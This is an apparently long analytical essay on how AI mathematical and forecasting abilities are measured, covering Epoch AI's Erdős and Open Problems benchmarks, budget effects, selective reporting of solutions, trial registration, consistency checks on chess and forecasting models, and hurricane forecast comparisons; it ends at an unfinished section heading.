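The most expensive solution to problem 74 cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest. This hardly matters with a $300 limit, because all ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 fit within it. With a $200 limit, four of the six solutions to problem 74 would have counted, and two of the four to problem 126. If those fractions were the true chances of success, one attempt at each problem would solve both one time in three, exactly one half the time, and neither one time in six. The same system could therefore score 0, 1 or 2 by luck, and luck matters most when the budget is close to the typical cost of a solution.

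The score would also vary by chance at higher budgets. If the fractions in the table are taken as the system's chances at those budgets, one attempt per problem would solve two of these five with a probability of 22%, three with 44%, four with 28% and all five with 6%. The score would therefore range from 2.9% to 7.4% of the 68 problems. These chances are rough because budgets and settings varied between attempts. The one-in-three rates for problems 548 and 571 are also probably too high, because the table includes only problems that were solved at least once.

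The system's four proofs for problem 126 appear to contain three distinct arguments, and its six disproofs for problem 74 also appear to contain three. This makes it less likely that either result depended on a single lucky idea.

A pricing mistake shows how fragile the official score is. When Epoch AI ran the test, OpenAI hadn't published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI metered its spending at an older model's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. In this run the system also disproved problem 1, for $405 at the real prices. Adamczewski and Bloom reasonably didn't count that solution, but at the assumed prices the same computation would have been within the budget and raised the score from two to three. A dollar limit is useful for judging what a solution costs, but it also means that a price cut can improve a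 system's score without any change to the system.

The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, an average of over $44,000 each. The official run nominally cost roughly $20,000, leaving about $200,000 for three more problems. Some of that money paid to solve problems 74 and 126 again, but the cost per solution still rose steeply after the easiest problems.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's results page listed 17 solved conjectures, 12 more than Epoch had solved in its own attempts with GPT-6 Astra. Many of the solutions came from the proofs OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's system didn't work under the same rules, so these solutions don't give it a score on the benchmark, but they show that far more of the list could be solved than the first run suggested.

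### When failure may be the right answer

Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of Open Problems have no solution its verifiers could accept. In some cases, the object the AI system is asked to find may not exist. In others, it may be too large to check. Epoch AI removed one problem in September because it had lost confidence that a small enough counterexample existed.

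Impossible problems would have a large effect on a score. If between 10% and 40% of 50 problems are impossible, a system that has solved 15 has solved between a third and a half of the possible ones. The effect is similar when a system solves nothing. A system that fails ten solvable problems probably has a success rate below 26%, but if four of the ten were impossible, that limit rises to 39%.

Epoch AI replies that successes are still clear, and that failure on every problem at a given level is probably informative too, more so as the list grows. That is fair for a large set of problems, but failure on a single problem is evidence about the problem as well as the system. Suppose a problem has a 70% chance of being solvable, and a system would solve it half the time if it is. After one failure, the chance that a solution exists drops to 54%. As systems improve, their failures increasingly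 suggest that a problem has no solution rather than that the systems lack ability. In the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Litt concludes that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

Lean removes most of this ambiguity for the Erdős problems, because a system can prove or disprove a conjecture. The exception is a conjecture that Lean's axioms can't settle.

### A narrow part of mathematics

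Epoch AI says it would ideally use a random sample of all unsolved problems, but its actual set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and towards tasks that ask for a concrete object. AI systems may be unusually good at this sort of task, for example because they can use their own verifier-like program to test thousands of candidates. In July 2026, Romik expected that for at least a year AI's breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects.

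Later results suggest that AI can do much more than find counterexamples. Three of GPT-6 Astra's five Erdős solutions are proofs of general statements. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's list contains only successes, so we can't tell from it whether counterexamples are easier for AI.

This weakens the objection without removing it. Lean can express many more problems than a custom verifier can, but only those whose definitions are in its mathematical library, Mathlib. Both benchmarks also supply the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was as famous for the questions he asked as for his theorems. They quote Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. A system could solve all 68 conjectures without showing that it can come up with statements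 worth proving.

The selection also depends on the taste of very few people. Bloom chose the Erdős list alone, and he is one of the three board members for Open Problems, so the two benchmarks are not independent judgments of which problems matter. He had previously criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, partly because many of its problems were obscure and nobody had tried hard to solve them. Curating the list addresses that criticism, and publishing it in advance prevents anyone from calling a problem important only after an AI has solved it.

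Such a list can still be wrong about difficulty. Problem 548 had been open since 1962, and one survey called it among the most tantalising in its field, but GPT-6 Astra's proof was surprisingly short. The short proof doesn't make the result less important to mathematicians, but it does make the problem's age and reputation a less reliable guide to its difficulty. Bloom advises people to read the methods and experts' assessments of them, not just the scorecard.

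### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A verifier checks what its programmer wrote down, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. Litt warns that some verifiers may test something weaker than the real problem. A company could also run a clever search on a supercomputer for a month and find the required object without the new idea that was supposed to make the problem interesting. Epoch AI listed these possibilities before any system had solved a problem, so that it couldn't be accused of inventing excuses afterwards.

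Verifiers can also reject correct solutions. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers wouldn't reliably recognise correct ones. One was the knot problem, which Epoch AI had used at launch as its example of a breakthrough. Any AI failures on those two problems were therefore not good evidence that AI couldn't solve them.

Lean removes doubt about the proof itself, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Erdős sometimes stated his problems loosely, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI system that attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, belonging to seven different problems. Only four of the seven were unambiguously settled. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set of numbers. The system disproved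 the statement under one definition of density and proved it under another, and the statement is still open under a third.

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the statement that best represented each problem when several existed, and reviewed the 18 that AI had formalised for the benchmark. Epoch AI was looking for more expert reviewers when the benchmark launched. Reviewing statements is much less work than refereeing, because a reviewer reads each short statement once, however many systems later attempt the problem. But an error in a statement, like an error in an answer key, affects every system's score.

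### The cost of writing it in Lean

A mathematician can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof has to build on results already formalised in Lean. If a theorem is missing from the library, the system must prove it from the ground up. Epoch AI gives the extreme case of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof that resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A later formalisation ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that the library lacked.

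A system with a $300 budget could therefore find the right argument and still fail. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The size of the underestimate will also vary by subject, because it depends on which theorems volunteers have formalised so far, so two conjectures that are equally hard to prove on paper can differ greatly in difficulty in Lean.

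This was one reason Epoch AI didn't use Lean for Open Problems, where a system only has to produce the object and can use any method to find it. The two benchmarks therefore complement each other. Open Problems accepts unformalised solutions but covers few kinds of question, while the Erdős problems include general theorems but also test formalisation. A system that failed on both could still be good at mathematics in areas that neither covers.

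### When solutions become public

An unsolved problem can't have its full solution in a model's training data, which is a major advantage over older benchmarks. That advantage still held in late October for the Erdős problems, because every model Epoch AI had evaluated on them had training data ending in June 2026 or earlier, before the first of the 17 solutions.

Leaving the solved conjectures out of comparisons with later models is fair to everyone but discards the most informative items. The two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved are among the 17 removed, so its official score on the remaining 51 is zero, the same as the four systems it beat. The remaining problems are also harder on average. If a new system could have solved ten of the original 68 unaided, including eight of the 17, the filter alone would lower its score from 15% to 4%.

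A model's failures stay useful as evidence for longer than its successes. If a model can't solve a conjecture whose solution was in its training data, or one that an earlier system solved without help, that is evidence of weakness whatever else the training data contained.

### Which claims hold up?

Epoch AI encourages claims such as that AI has solved several moderately interesting open problems but has not yet made a major advance. The positive half of such a claim can be very secure, because a single verified solution shows that a system can sometimes solve a problem at that level, regardless of how many problems are on the list. GPT-6 Astra's results show that in September 2026 an AI system could, without human help and for under $300, settle a conjecture that would earn a mathematician a paper in a high-level journal. It did so in all ten attempts at two problems, so this wasn't a fluke.

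Evidence that AI systems can't solve problems at a given level is weaker than evidence that they can, and it goes out of date quickly. It depends on how many problems at that level have solutions, how many attempts people made, and how much they spent on each.

A claim about average ability is even harder to defend. The score of 3% doesn't mean that AI can solve 3% of open problems, because Bloom didn't draw his list at random, and even for similar problems the interval runs from 0.8% to about 10%. Epoch AI took its first results as a sign that AI breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon". That fairly described one system that had $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean. Within two months, people and AI systems working under other conditions had brought the total solved to a quarter of the list.

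## What does one announced solution prove?

When a developer announces that its AI system has solved a famous problem, one checked solution is enough to show that the system can solve such a problem. Working out how often it can do so also requires the denominator, meaning all the problems and attempts from which the developer drew its successes. Epoch AI calls the strongest results of early 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, and adds that several questions remain.

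### Unit distance and the Riemann hypothesis

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a drawing with a given number of points. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, and squeezing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Erdős conjectured that a regular grid is the best arrangement, but an OpenAI model found less symmetric patterns with many more pairs. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* dates the conjecture to 1946 and OpenAI's announcement to 20 May 2026.

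Adamczewski and Bloom count this solution among three that mark a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematics, because all three problems were famous and had been studied in many papers. That judgment doesn't depend on the model's success rate, which the announcement doesn't give. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying it evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but the statement doesn't give the size of the collection. One solution from ten problems would be a success rate of 10%, while one from 600 would be under 0.2%.

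The Riemann hypothesis, long the most prominent open question in mathematics, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, his attempts to have Claude write a readable version came to over 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code. The code is 17 million lines long, about fourteen times the length of the formalised unit distance proof.

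The two results show different abilities. Epoch AI describes the unit distance result as autonomous work by an AI system, whereas Alpöge guided Claude through repeated attempts, and his expertise played a major role. His proof therefore shows that an expert number theorist working with Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. It doesn't show whether Claude could have done so alone or with a less able mathematician, and nobody has counted the mathematicians who tried something similar and failed.

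Tao (2026) offers a good way to separate such claims in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of a lecture at that July's International Congress of Mathematicians. He states the general claim about AI as a template: some tools can do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some supervision, some success rate and some level of quality. If the developer discloses enough about a single solution, readers can replace most of these "somes" with specifics, but they can't determine the success rate from one solution.

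### Why a sample of one can be enough

Wang accepts a sample of one for important open problems because a success is very informative when its chance was near zero. But that low chance also means that a test made of such problems will usually end in failure, which provides almost no information because everyone expected it. Wang says that either we get no information from such a test or its problems are not that special.

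Information theory puts numbers on this. If a system has a chance p of solving a problem, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. When p is 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014, for an average of 0.08. A tester would need about twelve such problems to learn as much, on average, as from one problem that the system has an even chance of solving. A test with ten of them would produce ten failures 90% of the time.

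A surprising success is strong evidence only if the chance of accepting a wrong proof is lower than the system's chance of success, a drawback Wang doesn't discuss. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of solving a certain problem, and referees accept 1% of wrong proofs. Only about one in eleven of the proofs they accept will be right, so the low prior chance is a reason to doubt the announcement. A computer check removes most of this doubt, which is why mathematicians could be expected to accept Alpöge's proof before anyone had fully understood it.

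Wang adds that once a few successes have made another unsurprising, a small test has to meet the usual statistical standards again. By the autumn of 2026, one more solved Erdős problem no longer showed that AI could do something new, and the interesting question had become how many such problems it could solve and at what cost. Wang also suggests getting more information from each problem. An interviewer who gives a candidate one hard problem learns from watching the steps, while most AI tests record only a pass or a fail.

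### A hundred attempts and one announcement

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, and the developer makes 100 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success to announce is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or 87%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
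| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the developer had announced a single attempt in advance, a system that succeeds half the time would be 25 times as likely to solve the problem as one that succeeds 2% of the time. With 100 unannounced attempts, the better system is only 1.15 times as likely to succeed at least once, so an announced solution does little to show which of the two systems produced it.

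A correct solution is still correct if 99 other attempts failed, but announcing only the success makes it unreliable evidence of the system's general ability. It also matters whether the attempts were at one problem or many. A system that always solves 2% of problems and never solves the rest gains nothing from 100 attempts at the same problem, but if it tries 100 different problems, it has about an 87% chance of solving at least one.

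### Tao's complaints, and a fifth

Tao writes that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. In April, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he had described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Adamczewski and Bloom divide his criticism into four complaints: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination. Events of the past year illustrate all four.

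Reporting bias means that developers announce successes and keep quiet about failures. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Unreported failures also affect the complaint about costs. If OpenAI had spent $2,000 on each of 200 problems to get its ten solutions, each solution would have cost $40,000.

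It is hard to judge how much people guided a system when developers don't publish their prompts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the February batch, acknowledges that people made some suggestions about what to retry and chose the best of a few attempts to present. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about the August results, separates the roles more clearly, stating that staff helped with the manuscripts and the Lean versions while the system produced the mathematical arguments.

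Contamination is worst when a solution already exists in the literature. According to eWeek, this happened in October 2025, when an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems but it had only found solutions that others had published. Milder cases are harder to classify. A new proof may combine known techniques in a new order, as many human proofs do, and Adamczewski and Bloom say experts can take a long time to decide how much of it is new.

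Their fifth complaint, which is their own, is that developers don't test their systems on the same problems, so readers can't tell from an announcement whether a rival system would have done as well. For example, three other models turned out to be able to solve the hypergraph problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in March.

Tao also mentions the non-scientific incentives behind many announcements, and he complains that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be true. This criticism applies to sceptics as much as to the companies.

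### 372 out of 4,000

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says it drew on the advice of an independent group of mathematicians and published statistics on the number of problems attempted. Leech and colleagues give that number as about 4,000, so this time there was a denominator. The success rate was 372/4,000, or 9.3%, and its standard error is

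√(0.093 × 0.907/4,000) ≈ 0.0046,

or less than half a percentage point. By the standards of research mathematics this is extraordinarily precise, as the interval for First Proof's ten problems is about fifty points wide. But the interval of 8.4% to 10.2% covers only one source of uncertainty, and probably the least important.

A larger question is what to count as a solution. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

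| What counts as a solution | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, and the gap is about twelve times the standard error. The lowest is too strict a measure of success, because OpenAI is still adding Lean versions and a proof can be right without one. Even for the 42% with complete certificates, Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some problems, this is easy to check. For example, the release includes a proof that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a large region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The formal statement takes nine lines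 and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mistake.

Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for work at this level. These 17 proofs are under 5% of the 372, but they include only the faults that somebody noticed in four days. Some of the papers also depend on one another. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no general method can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and it relies on two other new results in the same release. An error in either result would also invalidate this proof.

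Even if one in ten of the roughly 216 papers without a full certificate were wrong, as one of ProofCouncil's ten proofs was in First Proof's October batch, the success rate would fall only from 9.3% to 8.8%.

The choice of problems could change the success rate much more. Suppose the model solves 30% of 1,000 easier problems and 2.4% of 3,000 harder ones. It then solves 300 + 72 = 372 of the 4,000, or 9.3%. With 3,000 easier problems and 1,000 harder ones, the same model would solve 924, or 23%. Both rates have a tiny standard error because each list has 4,000 problems, but we can't calculate from the totals which list is closer to mathematics as a whole. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the problems, the spending or both probably differed.

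### Three hours per result

OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. That average covers only the results. If the model used as much computing on each of the other 3,600 or so problems before failing, the total per result was nearly eleven times higher, at about 32 hours, or $1,100 to $11,000. That would still be cheap for a theorem that specialists had sought for decades. The average may also be a poor guide to the most famous result, the one on the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure.

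Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from one prompt to a single AI agent. That would leave little room for human guidance, and it is the main difference from Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis. But OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 proofs, so outsiders have to rely on its word for the other 362.

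A single prompt can also be run more than once. If the model had five independent attempts at every problem, with the same chance of success each time, solving 9.3% of the problems at least once would correspond to a success rate of 1.9% per attempt. Because the model was internal, nobody outside the company could test it on the same problems or compare it fairly with a rival.

On the points Tao complained about, the release was still clearly better than a list of successes alone. It gave a total number of problems and an average cost, and it concerned open problems, whose solutions a model can't simply look up.

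### Amazement and anger

Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one of the proofs would be "an instant Fields Medal" for a human, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments in the first few days. Tim Santens had considered the Riemann hypothesis result "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems of the field.

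Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. This is an example of the milder kind of contamination, because the trick was already in the literature. But Sauer, who knows the trick better than almost anyone, was stunned to see it used there and called the solutions deeply creative.

Henry Wilton, who was among the angriest, wrote that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that releasing so many solutions at once would be a great way to destroy the community that depends on them. He also objected that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often it failed. The complaint about failures seems too strong, given the statistics that OpenAI says it published. The complaint about selection matters more for interpreting the result, because the 9.3% figure means little unless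 readers know how OpenAI selected the problems.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, finds that position untenable because anybody may try to solve a mathematical problem, and anyone with a subscription will soon be able to do the same. But he wants mathematicians to hold AI companies to higher standards, and he reports that the papers are hard to use. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, and the release includes a proof of it with a Lean certificate. She found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without help from AI.

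Tao had proposed in August that a proof no human can properly explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. That is a sensible rule for journals, whose readers want to learn something from a proof. As a rule for measuring AI it would be misleading, because a system that produces a correct but unreadable proof has still found one. (Proofs and Prompts invited people to send in their reactions, so the collection shows the range of opinion and can't show how many mathematicians hold each view.)

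### What registration would add

Medical researchers register clinical trials before they begin, so that failed trials can't go unreported. An AI developer could do the same by publishing, before it starts, the list of problems, the version of the model, the number of attempts and the budget for each, what help people may give, and what will count as a solution. Epoch AI's fixed-budget runs on the Erdős problems already work much like this.

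With a registered list, mathematicians could see which fields the model failed in and compare the unsolved problems with the solved ones. A rival developer could run its own model on the same list under the same budget. Registration would also fix the meaning of "solved" before anyone had an interest in stretching it to cover special cases.

Registering a random sample of problems in advance could also save experts' time. If somebody had drawn 400 of the 4,000 problems at random before OpenAI started and registered them as the test, a success rate of 9.3% would have meant about 37 solutions. The estimated success rate for the full list would have had a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. At First Proof's 12 hours per solution, checking 37 proofs would take about 440 hours, against more than 4,400 for all 372. OpenAI could still have published everything else it found, while basing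 any claim about its success rate on the random 400.

Guided work like Alpöge's is harder to register in advance, since he couldn't have known how many attempts he would need or what he would have to contribute. A developer could at least record when such a project begins and what resources it uses, so that abandoned projects are still counted. The existence claim doesn't require registration or these records, because earlier failures don't affect whether the Lean code checks.

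Even with registration, a company can try 4,000 problems in private, register the 400 its model has already solved, and report a perfect score. To prevent this, someone outside the company has to choose the problems and keep them secret until the run begins.

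## What can be tested when nobody can check the answer?

Computers can't verify the answers to most questions that people would like to ask an advanced AI system. If a system puts the chance of a war at 3%, no program can check that figure, and it may be more accurate than the best specialists' estimates. Similarly, the strongest chess programs have for years played far better than any human, so a grandmaster can't reliably tell which of their evaluations are mistaken. A tester can still look for contradictions between a system's answers, wait for events to show which were right, or help weaker judges grade them.

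### Looking for contradictions

The first approach goes back to Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They ask a system several related questions whose right answers must obey a known rule. The probabilities of an event and its negation, for example, must add up to one. If the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on satisfy a relation P, and the true answers must then satisfy a relation Q, a system f is consistent when

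P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays at a superhuman level and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Swapping the two sides' positions shouldn't change the rating for the player to move. Rotating the board shouldn't change it either if there are no pawns, since only pawns have a fixed direction.

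| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they appeared in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move was played, it gave Black no chance of winning.

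When the program searched eight times as many positions, its failures fell by a factor of only three to seven. A genetic algorithm, which bred new test positions from the most inconsistent ones, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. The number of failures found therefore depends on how hard the tester looks, and only the random samples can show how common failures are.

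Leela still beats every human, so a contradiction can prove that one decision was wrong without saying much about overall strength.

Fluri and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's forecasts contradicted each other, and counted a contradiction as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 strongly contradicted itself on 11% of questions paired with their negations, 12.5% of paraphrased questions, and 59% of tests of Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A).

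*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter limit, which a forecaster reaches by giving an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the paper's negation checks.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples of inconsistent forecasts from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asked in separate chats, the model gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because controlling at least 75% means controlling at least 70%. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple consistency checks of the outcomes within a single event. Asking in separate chats may account for part of the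 difference, because a model then has no access to its earlier answers.

### How much error does a contradiction reveal?

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured contradictions in money. They gave language models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the chances of various returns on the next day. In one case the model gave these three probabilities, where a small move means one of up to one standard deviation:

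- a small fall: 40.00%
- a small rise: 38.33%
- a small move in either direction: 81.67%

The first two add up to only 78.33%. A gambler who could trade at these prices would buy one contract that pays $1 after a small fall and another that pays $1 after a small rise, together costing 78.33 cents. They would also sell a contract that pays $1 after either, for 81.67 cents. One of the contracts they bought would cover any payout they owed, so they would keep 3.34 cents whatever the stock did.

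Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows one exactly when they are inconsistent. The profit here, spread over the three $1 contracts, is 1.11 cents per dollar, so at least one of the three forecasts must be off by at least 1.11 percentage points. The contradiction sets no upper limit on the error, and all three forecasts could be off by 30 points.

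Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar to 19.9. Accuracy varied much less. Forecasters usually measure it with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. The more consistent models also tended to be the more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

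### Consistent and wrong

Despite that correlation, consistency can't simply stand in for accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% probability also passes several of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, including negation and paraphrase.

The checks also differ greatly in how well they track accuracy. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, inconsistency about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score (where lower is better) on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that failed it more often were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Stronger models are generally better at both logic and forecasting,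 which probably explains much of the overall correlation.

The link weakens when somebody tries to improve consistency directly. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 work out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong contradictions on negations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training on real outcomes also had mixed effects in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), where it reduced contradictions by 15% overall but made those on negations 46% worse.

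*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of repairing forecasts from GPT-5.1. Asking another language model to reconcile related forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the contradictions. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast needs correcting, but deciding which to change takes knowledge of the subject.

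*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. The nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 23.5% and 76.5%. Moving to that pair lowers the total squared error on the two questions by 0.026, whatever happens. But if China does blockade or quarantine Taiwan, the original 35% was the better forecast of that event. Making the two forecasts consistent therefore guarantees a lower total error, but not a better forecast on the question that matters to the user.

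### Letting events provide the answer key

An experiment can produce an answer that nobody had when the test began. The tester asks the system to predict the result, seals the prediction, and opens it when the experiment is over. Sealing keeps the prediction from influencing the experimenters. If the tester also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes when anyone alters the text, outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed the prediction.

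The best-known contest of this kind is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which biologists have run every two years since 1994. Laboratories provide the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional shapes they have measured but not published, or will soon measure. Teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 got a median score of about 92 out of 100 at CASP, a protein structure prediction contest in which a score of 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. The result convinced biologists quickly. No team could have looked up the answers, every team had the same list of proteins, and poor predictions were counted along with good ones. But CASP needs laboratories to hold back their results for a while, and it can include only proteins whose structures somebody has chosen to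 measure.

Asking a model about past events avoids the wait for an outcome, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that information from after the event can leak into such tests in many ways. The model may have read about the outcome in training, for example, or a search tool may return a page updated after the event.

A drawback of waiting is that the system may be out of date by the time the results are in. Yuan and colleagues' main test used questions published between May and July 2026, and their results came out in November. By then, GPT-5.1 was a year old and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2.

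Comparing good forecasters also takes many events. Suppose one forecaster always says 70%, another always says 60%, and the events really do happen 70% of the time. The expected difference between their Brier scores is only 0.01, while on a single event the difference has a standard deviation of 0.092. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester needs about

(2.8 × 0.092/0.01)² ≈ 660

independent events. Sports and share prices can supply that many in a season, but wars and pandemics can't.

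### The 2026 hurricane season

Hurricane forecasts are nearly ideal for testing. Forecasters publish predictions several times a day, and within five days anyone can measure how far the storm's centre was from the predicted position.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports results up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. It was also more accurate at most time ranges in 2025. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on storm strength, and an older method that blends several models did best.

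Checking predictions against outcomes can also reveal weaknesses that an overall score would hide. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths very well, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than using historical averages.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. Its forecasters could therefore have matched the model's accuracy by copying it, so the comparison was not between AI and unaided people.

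They had a good reason not to, as Lowry explains. Computer models can shift a storm's predicted path back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials who must decide on an evacuation need a steadier forecast. The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, which average error doesn't measure. With Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast, but at first its predicted path jumped around far more.

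There are also far fewer separate events than forecasts. If a model misjudges the winds steering a storm, its forecasts for that storm will probably be wrong for days. Suppose a model makes 20 five-day forecasts for each of 20 storms, and the errors within a storm have a correlation of 0.5. By the design effect for clustered problems, the 400 forecasts carry as much information as about 38 independent ones.

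Counting storms instead of forecasts gives a similar result. If one forecaster were better on two storms in three, a tester would need about 70 storms for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a sign test. The Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together produce roughly 30 named storms in an average year, so collecting 70 would take more than two seasons. A test that also used the size of the errors would take less time.

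The September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the first of 2026, Isaias, formed in October. Conventional models initially predicted that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. That forecast was valuable to people in the storm's path, but it is only one case for comparing the models. DeepMind's model has now led for two seasons, which is stronger evidence.

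### Judges who know less than the system

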